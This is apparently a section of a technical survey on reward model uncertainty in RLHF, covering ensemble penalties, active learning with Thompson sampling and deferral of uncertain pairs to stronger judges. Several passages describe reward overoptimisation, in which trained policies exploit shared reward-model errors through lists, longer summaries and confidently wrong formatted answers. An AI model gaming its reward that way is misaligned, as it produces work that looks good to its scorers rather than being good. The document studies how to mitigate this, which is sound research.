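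Calibration can therefore persist through at least a short period of optimisation. But the run lasted only 100 steps, and the judge assessed correctness, which is easier to define than preference.

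## Penalising uncertain rewards during optimisation

Developers can use uncertainty estimates to steer best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning away from responses with doubtful scores, usually by subtracting from each reward a penalty that grows with its uncertainty. The penalty works only on errors that the uncertainty estimate can detect.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Picking the response with the highest reward favours responses whose reward is too high, as well as good responses. If a response's true quality and the error in its reward are independent and Gaussian with equal variances, half of the gain in reward from best-of-n is error, for any n.

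Eisenstein and colleagues estimated how much of the apparent gain from optimisation disappears under other reward models. They used a reward model with 3 billion weights to pick the best of 64 summaries, then rescored the winner with other models trained on the same comparisons. The winner's gain over an average summary was 2.21 points by the original model's scores, 1.96 by those of models that shared its pretraining, and 1.68 by those of models with different pretraining. The drop from 2.21 to 1.68 is 24% of the apparent gain, and the share was the same when there were two summaries to choose from. The true loss is probably larger, since the other models may make some of the same mistakes.

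With errors like these, quality still rises as n grows, but more slowly than the reward. Overoptimisation, where quality falls, happens only when errors are larger on unusual responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw and gets a reward of 6 although its true quality is −1. For every other response, the reward equals the quality, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

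| Responses drawn (n) | Average reward of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | −1.0 |

A test set of 1,000 responses would contain about one exploit, so ordinary accuracy would hardly change.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the set-up that Yang and colleagues used to test Laplace-LoRA. In this set-up, a smaller proxy reward model learns from the labels of a large "gold" reward model, whose scores count as true quality. Researchers measure how much a policy has been optimised by its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, they usually calculate this as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 8.4 nats for n = 12,500.

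For reinforcement learning, the gold reward follows

gold reward = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training set. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, quality rises until the divergence reaches about 20 nats and is back at its starting level by about 148. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem.

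The decline can be steep on tasks with checkable answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-n with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

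### Rules for combining members

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning K rewards into one:

- the mean, r̄;
- the minimum, which is the lowest reward any member gives;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, r̄ − λ · (1/K) · Σ (r_k − r̄)².

Suppose three members score responses A, B and C, with λ = 0.5.

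| Response | Members' rewards | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |
| B | 6, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.00 |

If the choice is only between A and B, which have the same mean reward, both cautious rules choose A. That is the right choice if the first member scores B too high. But if the first member is the only one that detects what makes B good, the rules reject the better response.

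Now suppose C is a long, neatly formatted answer that is wrong, with a true quality of 0. All three rules choose it. Raising λ makes no difference, because the ensemble members all give C the same score and so its variance is zero.

A heavy penalty can even favour shared errors. For example, a fourth response, D, might really be good and get rewards of 7, 6 and 5. D has a higher mean reward than C, but its variance is 0.67, so the variance rule selects C once λ exceeds 1.5. When the penalty rules out responses with errors that members disagree about, some of their replacements will have errors that members share.

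Both cautious rules require the ensemble members' rewards to have no offsets from one another. The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same choices. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this rescaling by subtracting the standard deviation, which doubles along with the mean. They also tried using the median reward.

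### What the early experiments found

Coste and colleagues optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and used a gold reward model with 7 billion. Each ensemble had five members, which differed in the random initialisation of the final layer and in the order of the data. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

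In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of the 44-million-weight model raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Using the ensemble's minimum or the variance penalty led to no observed overoptimisation, but using its mean did lead to overoptimisation when labels were noisy.

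The table shows the ensemble's win rates with noisy labels, meaning how often the gold model preferred the ensemble's result to a single reward model's. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Proxy size | Method | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
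| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging alone gave most of the benefit in best-of-n. Under PPO, which moves the policy much further, the penalty added seven or eight points.

The cautious rules stopped overoptimisation under PPO only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which held back the policy so much that quality suffered. As expected from the theory, with noisy labels the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty.

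This set-up is favourable to ensembles. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so if they have a bias towards long answers, for example, every member can learn it without that counting as an error. The flipped labels are random, so they don't favour any particular kind of response.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained reward models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds for each size, and used a larger reward model to judge the results. The table gives win rates over the starting policy when five-member ensembles of the 3-billion-weight models picked the best of 64 summaries. Single models averaged 85.3%.

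| Members differ in | Mean | Mean − standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuning seed | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 86.8% |

The source of the ensemble's diversity mattered more than the rule for combining its reward estimates. The plain mean did best overall, though the cautious rules were ahead by a point or less on the smallest networks.

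Reinforcement learning on the same task shows both the benefits and the limits of an ensemble. When the researchers cut the KL weight from 0.03 to 0.01, letting the policy move further from the reference policy, the judged reward changed as follows:

| Reward models | 770 million weights | 220 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.51 → 1.43 | −0.46 → −1.78 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.66 → 1.56 | −0.46 → −1.31 |
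| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.85 → 2.04 | −0.34 → −0.82 |

With the medium-sized models, only the pretraining ensemble still gained from further optimisation. With the smallest, all three got worse.

The researchers then found several real cases of response C. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward model scored factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, even though each had its own pretraining seed. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved to regions where all the members make the same extrapolation errors.

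A separate language model judge, which had not seen the preference data, detected more overoptimisation than the large reward model trained on those data. A developer who checks an ensemble with another model trained on the same preference data will therefore tend to overrate the ensemble.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which retrained reward models over several rounds, also found little difference between the rules for combining their rewards and recommends choosing one based on compute. Averaging rewards and taking the minimum both gained most when the reward models grew from 70 million to 160 million weights.

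### When averaging helps, and its limit

This pattern fits the earlier split of errors into shared and individual parts, of which averaging shrinks only the individual part. Afrin and Shihab extend that argument from average errors to the errors that selection finds. If v is the variance of the averaged reward's error and a search picks the best of n responses, then apart from any constant offset for the prompt,

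expected overstatement of the winner ≤ √(2v · log n)

The expected loss in quality, compared with the best response available, is at most twice that.

With n = 64 and an error variance of 1 for each member, the bound on overstatement is 2.88 for a single model. Five members with independent errors lower it to 1.29. If the correlation between errors is 0.8, five members lower it only to 2.64, and adding more members cannot bring it below 2.58.

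The theorem assumes that errors have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v. When exploits are rare, v may have to be much larger than the variance a developer would measure. In the first example, the exploit has an error of 7 and occurs once in 1,000 responses. If every member shares it, the error variance is 0.049. Using that as v gives a bound of 0.8 for n = 1,000, but the true average overstatement is 4.4. Covering the tail requires a v of about 3.5, which raises the bound to 7.0. A developer who measured errors on 500 responses would have a 61% chance of seeing no exploit.

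For response C, the bound is correct but hard to use, because v must include the members' shared error, which can't be detected from their scores. Afrin and Shihab propose estimating v with two outside measures of quality whose own errors are unrelated. On mathematics problems with 80 calibration pairs, this gave a bound no better than the known range of the scores. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs. In reinforcement learning, the limit on errors must also keep holding after each step of the search, given everything the search has already tried, and policy training can easily break this condition.

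Their measurements suggest that the shared part of the error is large, since four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured quality with another reward model, whose mistakes look like errors that all four models share. Using four models instead of one cut the overstatement of the best of 32 responses from 1.19 to 0.80 on a standardised scale, but the loss in quality fell only from 1.80 to 1.62.

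They also compared six rules on a panel of five models, including the minimum, an uncertainty penalty and weights based on the error covariance. None chose correct answers significantly more often than the plain mean. The test was too small to show whether any rule was better, since the mean was right on 12 of 120 problems and the best rules on 13.

### Deriving the penalty from the posterior

Hahami and colleagues ask what single number should replace the reward when a developer has a whole distribution p(r) for it, from an ensemble or a Bayesian posterior. They imagine an adversary who may swap p for a worse distribution Q but pays β · KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The adversary's best choice multiplies p by e^(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. The expected reward plus the adversary's payment then comes to

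r̃ = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)]

The rules in the table are special cases. When β is very large, the adversary makes no change and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the minimum. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

At β = 1, the exact formula gives A a score of 2.99 and B a score of 1.78. The variance version gives B 0.67, which is lower than any member's reward. Three values fit a Gaussian poorly, and the approximation penalises B for spread both above and below the mean.

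Hahami and colleagues suggest using the policy's own KL weight as β, so that λ needs no tuning. They acknowledge that the two settings serve different purposes and needn't be equal. The suggestion works poorly when the KL weight is small. A KL weight of 0.01 worked for Coste and colleagues, but it would set λ to 50, whereas they report good results with a λ of 0.5. Response B would then get a reward of about −230. The exact formula is safer because it gives 1.01 and can never go below the lowest member's score. With few members it is still sensitive to a single low score, but the variance is no more reliable, since its typical sampling error with five members is 71%.

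The posterior alone doesn't imply a penalty for uncertainty. The same paper derives a formula with the opposite sign, which gives μ + σ²/(2β) in the Gaussian case, by treating a high reward as evidence that a response is optimal and averaging over the uncertainty. The minus sign in the penalty comes from the additional assumption of an adversary, which is reasonable when an optimiser is searching for errors.

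The adversary also cannot change the reward for response C. It can only reweight rewards that have nonzero probability under p, so if p puts all its probability on 5, r̃ is 5 for every β. The derivation requires a posterior that is calibrated on the policy's responses, and three ensemble members that agree on a wrong score don't provide one. A posterior that kept its prior variance on unfamiliar features could lead to a penalty for C, but only if C had such features.

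### Penalties based on unfamiliarity

Some methods measure directly how unusual a response is, so they don't need members to disagree. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) subtracts a multiple of

√(hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

where h is the response's feature vector, measured from a reference point, and Σ is the covariance of features among responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. This resembles the standard deviation from a Bayesian linear head, except that typical responses take the place of training comparisons. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and use its prediction error as the penalty.

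Either penalty could lower response C's score if long, formatted answers were rare before optimisation. Neither would penalise a flaw that typical responses already have, and both also lower the scores of good but unusual answers.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty's weight on GSM8K at n = 512. They standardised the reward and the penalty, then mixed them on a scale from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone).

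| Weight on the penalty | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.2% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |

Choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward worked nearly as well as the best mixture of typicality and reward. On BIG-Bench Hard it did better, at 22.1% against 11.0% for the combined score. The penalty should therefore be heavier when the reward model is less reliable, and if the model is extremely unreliable, a developer should stop using its scores.

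These tasks suit the method because typical answers to school mathematics problems are often correct. In the example the researchers analyse, the wrong answer with a high reward also ignored the required format. For a request such as writing a poem, however, the most typical response is unlikely to be the best.

Pan and colleagues apply their intervals in another way, by shrinking an uncertain response's influence on each policy update instead of lowering its reward.

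### Setting the weight

Best-of-n is a convenient place to tune λ, because changing it only changes which response wins. The members need to score each response once.

1. Convert each member's rewards to margins over a reference response, and divide them all by one number so that the average margin has a standard deviation of about 1.
2. Draw 256 responses to each of a few hundred held-out prompts and score them with every member.
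3. Find the winners for λ = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, at n = 4, 16, 64 and 256.
4. Ask people to compare each winner with a response from the starting policy. Where two settings choose the same response, one label serves for both.
5. Keep the smallest λ for which quality doesn't fall as n grows. If 0 passes, use the mean.

Reinforcement learning usually moves further from the starting policy than best-of-256 sampling does, so this λ is only an initial value for it. The developer should also add a small KL penalty and periodically label new responses during training.

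If the penalty weight λ is too small, the average reward keeps rising while people's ratings level off or fall, and the ensemble members disagree more and more about the policy's responses. If λ is too large, the policy's responses become bland, people rate them barely better than the starting policy's, and many penalised rewards are lower than the lowest reward from any member.

Falling ratings with low disagreement between ensemble members suggest that the members share an error. Raising λ won't help and may make the problem worse, as with responses C and D. The developer then needs to collect new comparisons that include the exploit, add a member with different pretraining, or stop optimisation earlier.

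How early to stop depends on how many comparisons trained the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which responses have independent Gaussian qualities with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats,

gain in quality ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimising beyond K ≈ log(pM) can't raise this limit and risks exploiting errors. Within this model the limit applies to any use of the comparisons, so no penalty computed from them can get round it.

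They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward in best-of-n grew roughly as √(log M), a fit that explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well.

Because p is unknown in practice, a developer can't calculate the right amount of optimisation from the formula alone, but can use it to estimate how that amount should change with more data. With ten times as many comparisons, the developer can allow about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, or make n about ten times larger in best-of-n.

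## Choosing which comparisons to label and when to defer

Penalizing uncertain rewards doesn't remove the uncertainty, but a developer can also pay for additional judgments that do. In active learning, the developer labels the most informative comparisons to improve the reward model. In deferral, the developer sends an uncertain pair to a more reliable judge, such as a person or a stronger language model, and uses that verdict instead of the reward model's. Both methods only need uncertainty estimates that rank pairs sensibly, so an estimate can help even if its size is wrong.

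### Why pairs near 0.5 are a poor choice

Uncertainty sampling, a simple rule for active learning, labels the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. In the first section's example, three models gave response A probabilities of 0.88, 0.62 and 0.27, which average 0.59. Suppose that on another pair all three give 0.5. Uncertainty sampling would choose the second pair, but its label can't favour one model over another because all three give the same probability. On the first pair, a label for A would change the models' posterior probabilities from a third each to 50%, 35% and 15%.

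Gleave and Irving suspected that label noise varied a lot between their pairs of summaries and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty.

Two common rules avoid the problem by measuring how much the models disagree. One chooses the pair with the largest information gain, which is the epistemic part of the entropy. It is 0.14 nats for the first pair and 0 for the second. The other rule chooses the pair for which the models' probabilities have the largest variance. When disagreement is small, the information gain is roughly the variance divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the average probability. For the same variance, a pair with an average of 0.9 therefore has about 2.8 times the information gain of a pair with an average of 0.5.

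### Thompson sampling

Both disagreement rules can request labels for comparisons between two responses that are too bad to use. Thompson sampling avoids this by drawing one reward model from the posterior and acting as if it were correct, so it chooses each response with roughly the posterior probability that the response is best. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes a version for an ensemble of language models, in which one randomly chosen member generates both responses to a prompt.

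Double Thompson sampling uses two draws to choose a pair:

1. Generate N responses to a prompt.
2. Draw one posterior sample and take the response it scores highest.
3. Draw another sample and take its highest-scoring response. If this is the same response, draw again, and after a set number of failures pick the second response at random.
4. Ask a labeller to compare the two.

Suppose the posterior consists of three equally likely samples, which score four responses as follows.

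| Response | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| C | −3.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| D | 0.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |

The variance rule compares C with D, because C's probability of beating D is 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05 in the three samples. But both responses rank below A and B in every sample. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, which is the only comparison that affects the choice of the best response.

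### Choosing responses with an epistemic neural network

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested these rules with an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input, the index z, and returns a reward r(x, y | z). Each value of z gives a different plausible reward function, so drawing z at random takes the place of drawing a posterior sample.

In their simple network, z selects one of ten small heads on the frozen embeddings of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. Each head has two layers of 128 units and an anchoring penalty, so the network is the same kind of ensemble that *RewardUQ* tested.

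For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses and a selection rule picked two. The labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro, which drew each label at random from its Bradley–Terry probability. The labels were noisy, with two draws for the same pair agreeing only 62% of the time on average. The researchers trained the heads further after every 32 labels. To measure progress, they used the learned reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and recorded how often the simulator preferred that response to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

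Double Thompson sampling matched the quality that random selection reached with 30,000 labels, using about a tenth as many. The best rule without uncertainty estimates, which favours responses with high predicted rewards, did much worse than double Thompson sampling. The variance rule did very well at first but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling, as the example of C and D would suggest.

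The researchers also checked the uncertainty estimates directly, using the joint probability that a model gives to several labels. In the three-model example, the probability that two labellers both pick A is the average of 0.88², 0.62² and 0.27², or 0.41. A single model that gives A the average probability of 0.59 would put the probability of both picking A at 0.35. The two kinds of model can therefore do equally well on single labels but differ on joint predictions. After 40,000 labels, the epistemic network and a single head had similar losses on single labels, but the epistemic network had a much lower joint loss.

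### A larger test in 2026

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a Gemma model with 9 billion weights. The reward model has 100 uncertainty heads, each of which adds a fixed random network to a trainable one. Only a separate main head trains the shared network. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses, and the system requests a label for the pair with the largest variance in preference probability. The policy and reward model update after every 64 labels.

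With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. However, the ordinary version collected all its comparisons from the starting policy, so the tenfold saving also includes the benefit of updating the policy as labels arrive. Adding a small constant to the training signal also helped, by stopping the policy from collapsing. The fairest test of the uncertainty estimates compares the system with a version that has the same updates but chooses two of the 16 responses to label at random. The uncertainty-guided version did better, but the paper shows the gap only as a curve.

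Asghari and colleagues also forecast a 1,000-fold saving in labels at a million labels. The forecast extrapolates the curve for ordinary RLHF from 200,000 labels, where the data end, to a billion, 5,000 times as many. The labels again came from a simulator, this time built on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The later system uses the variance rule, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. One possible reason for this choice is that a policy that improves during training writes fewer very poor responses, so the rule wastes fewer labels on them.

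### Why these ensembles helped when the summary ensembles didn't

These results seem to contradict those of Gleave and Irving, whose ensembles were no better than random selection at choosing summaries to label. The number of labels can't explain the difference, because Gleave and Irving used 4,096 and double Thompson sampling was already far ahead by about 3,000.

Shared pretraining does not rule out active learning either. All ten heads in Dwaracherla and colleagues' ensemble used the same frozen network, so they had less freedom to differ than fully fine-tuned members would. The anchoring penalty may have compensated for this.

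The number of candidate comparisons differed much more. Gleave and Irving's procedure picked one of 16 existing comparisons at each step, whereas 100 new responses to a prompt give 4,950 possible pairs.

The two studies also measured success differently. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy on ordinary pairs, and random training pairs suit that goal well. Dwaracherla and colleagues measured the quality of the best of 100 responses, which depends on ranking the top few correctly, and double Thompson sampling concentrates its labels on those top responses. Part of the reduction in labels would therefore remain even if the uncertainty estimates were mediocre.

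Finally, the simulator's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, unlike human labels. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, but the wider choice of pairs and the different measure of success seem the most likely explanations. A developer with a fixed set of unlabelled pairs will probably benefit less than one who can generate new responses.

### A Kalman filter in 200 dimensions

An ensemble has to retrain as labels arrive. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık avoid this with PreferenceEKF, which keeps a Gaussian over a few directions in weight space and adjusts it after each label. The full weights are

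θ = Az + θ*

where θ* is a set of weights from brief training on eight labels, z has 200 numbers, and A is a fixed matrix that maps z to changes in the weights. The columns of A are the main directions in which the weights moved during that brief training. Random directions also work if there are enough of them.

The Gaussian over z has mean μ and covariance Σ. For a comparison with predicted probability p and label y (1 or 0), let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to z. An extended Kalman filter then makes the update

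H = p(1 − p) · g

K = ΣH / (HᵀΣH + v)

μ ← μ + K · (y − p), Σ ← Σ − K · HᵀΣ

The mean moves in proportion to how surprising the label was, and the covariance shrinks in the direction the comparison tested. The noise variance v is fixed at 0.07. When both options are equally likely to be preferred, the label has a variance of 0.25, so the filter treats it as at least 3.6 times more informative than it is. Zhou and Bıyık found that performance was sensitive to v and to the width of the prior.

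The experiments used 12 simulated control tasks with walking robots, a robotic hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. The reward models had two layers of 64 units and learned from 60 further comparisons of short movement clips, with labels simulated from the true reward. The baselines were a five-member ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation and LLMCMC, which runs a Markov chain over the last layer only. All of them chose comparisons by information gain.

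The table compares the methods by the area under the curve of held-out log-likelihood over the 60 labels, on a normalised scale.

| Method | Gain from choosing labels over random labels | Lead of PreferenceEKF, both choosing labels |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.25 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| LLMCMC | 0.03 | 0.01 |

PreferenceEKF performed best or tied for best, but choosing its labels rather than picking them at random made no significant difference (p = 0.077). The ensemble gained most from choosing its labels but, judging from the figures, apparently still did worse than PreferenceEKF with random labels. On these tasks, improving how a method learned from each label helped more than choosing the labels better.

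With real labels from crowd annotators, choosing which comparisons to label did not improve any method's results. Policies trained on the different reward models also performed about equally well.

PreferenceEKF's clearest advantage was speed. A run with chosen labels took 12 minutes, compared with about an hour for the ensemble, 355 minutes for Laplace and 780 minutes for LLMCMC. Much of the speedup comes from processing only the newest label, while the baselines retrained on all of them.

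The low calibration errors mentioned earlier are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test data always listed the preferred clip second.

Zhou and Bıyık say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models built on large language models. Storage is one obstacle, because A has 200 numbers for every weight. At two bytes per number, A would take up 3.2 TB for a model with 8 billion weights, but only 16 GB for a LoRA adapter with 40 million. The filter also keeps a single Gaussian, so it can't represent separate modes.

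### What the theory guarantees

Theorists measure a selection method by its regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. In *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (2020), Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues studied the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a numerical reward. They proved that Thompson sampling with SGLD samples can limit regret to logarithmic growth in the number of rounds, the best possible rate. Each round needs a fixed number of steps and a fixed batch size, because the chain starts from the previous round's sample and the posterior has moved only slightly. *Accelerating Approximate Thompson Sampling with Underdamped Langevin Monte Carlo* (2024) continues this work with a sampler that uses momentum.

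The samples have to become more accurate as data accumulate. Suppose a good option gives a reward of 1 and a bad one gives 0, but the sampler values the bad option at 2 in 1% of its draws, however much data it has. The player then chooses the bad option at least 1% of the time indefinitely and loses about 10,000 in reward over a million rounds. The chains described earlier, which divide their samples wrongly between modes, can have a permanent error of this kind. But with 20,000 labels, a 1% error wastes only about 200 of them, so a method without the guarantee may still be useful.

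Large reward models don't meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires the log-likelihood of every observation to curve downwards in all directions of weight space, which rules out multiple modes. Even a linear Bradley–Terry head fails this condition, because one comparison adds curvature only along its own feature difference. The proof also uses a posterior flattened by a temperature of at least 8d, where d is the number of weights, so a head with 2,048 weights would need a temperature above 16,000. Finally, the theorem assumes that the observations are numerical rewards rather than preferences.

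In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) prove that, when learning from preferences, regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, so the average loss per round halves when T quadruples. Their algorithm compares behaviour from a new policy with behaviour from an older one. The proof assumes that the true value function belongs to the class the learner searches, that this class is closed under the standard update for value functions, and that the learner knows the prior. It also assumes that the learner can sample from the exact posterior, which no sampler for a large network can do.

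Feng and Fu's bound also grows with the Bellman eluder dimension, which measures how long a model can keep making large errors in new situations while fitting all the earlier ones. This dimension may be enormous for a neural network. Another factor in the bound depends on the flattest part of the logistic curve, where labels carry little information about the size of a margin. Feng and Fu give this factor as 2 for the Bradley–Terry model, but by their own definition it is about 150 if margins can reach 5.

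The theory therefore gives a reason to try Thompson sampling on a reward model but no way to predict how many labels it will save.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Deferral is useful when the better judge is too slow or expensive to use on every pair. Xu and colleagues combined a preference model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before judging. The preference model's uncertainty is higher for pairs unlike its training data, and its accuracy falls as its uncertainty rises. The paper doesn't report how strongly uncertainty and accuracy are correlated, so the gain from deferral is a better guide to how useful the uncertainty estimate is.

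The researchers sent every pair above an uncertainty threshold to the judge and compared the result with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
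| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The most uncertain pairs were worth sending to the judge first, because later calls added less. On RewardBench, the first 274 calls added 1.9 percentage points (0.7 per 100 calls), and the next 996 added 2.4 points (0.24 per 100). On RM-Bench, which has four times as many pairs, the gain stayed close to 0.27 points per 100 calls until 44% of the pairs had been sent, then fell to 0.09 for the rest.

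Comparing methods at an equal number of judge calls slightly overstates the benefit of selecting pairs by uncertainty, because the judge takes longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave an accuracy of 90.6%. Random selection could send 42.5% of pairs in 541 seconds and reached 89.1%. Selecting by uncertainty therefore gains 1.5 percentage points for equal time, compared with 2.4 for equal calls.

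Many errors also stay below the uncertainty threshold, so they aren't sent to the judge. In RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, the preference model alone was right only 44.9% of the time. Sending 44.1% of all RM-Bench pairs to the judge raised accuracy on the Hard comparisons to 65.3%, still far below the judge's own 78.9%. A learned preference for elaborate style leads to confident errors, which distance from the training data doesn't necessarily reveal.

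Deferral can still be more accurate than either judge alone when the two make different mistakes. On RewardBench's chat category, the preference model scored 95.8% and DeepSeek-R1 95.5%, and the two combined scored 98.3%.

### Deferral during reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues then used the combination to train a policy on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses per prompt. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

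| Share of pairs sent | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Deferring uncertain pairs to a better judge did better than deferring random pairs at every threshold, but the gains over no deferral were small. Deferring random pairs seemed to make the policy worse at first. If that drop was due to chance, differences of one or two points are weak evidence of a real effect.

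Deferring to a judge could also distort the scale of the margins. The judge returns only a winner or a tie, and the system converts a win into a preference probability close to 1, and then into a margin. A probability of 0.99, for example, becomes a margin of 4.6. If the preference model had given the pair a margin of 0.5, sending it to the judge would make its influence on the policy update about nine times as large. A developer can reduce this effect by setting the judge's margin to match how often the judge is right on held-out pairs.

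The share of pairs that a fixed uncertainty threshold sends to the judge depends on the data. A threshold of 1.30 sent over 40% of the pairs on both benchmarks but only 9% during policy training. To keep the judge within a budget, a developer can set the threshold from the uncertainties of recent responses and update it as the policy changes.

Xu and colleagues used each verdict once, for the current policy update. They point out that adding the verdicts to the preference model's training data would turn deferral into active learning, but they didn't test this. It could reduce calls to the judge over time, because the model would learn to handle the kinds of pairs it had deferred. A developer would still need to send the judge a small random share of confident pairs to find errors that the uncertainty estimate misses.
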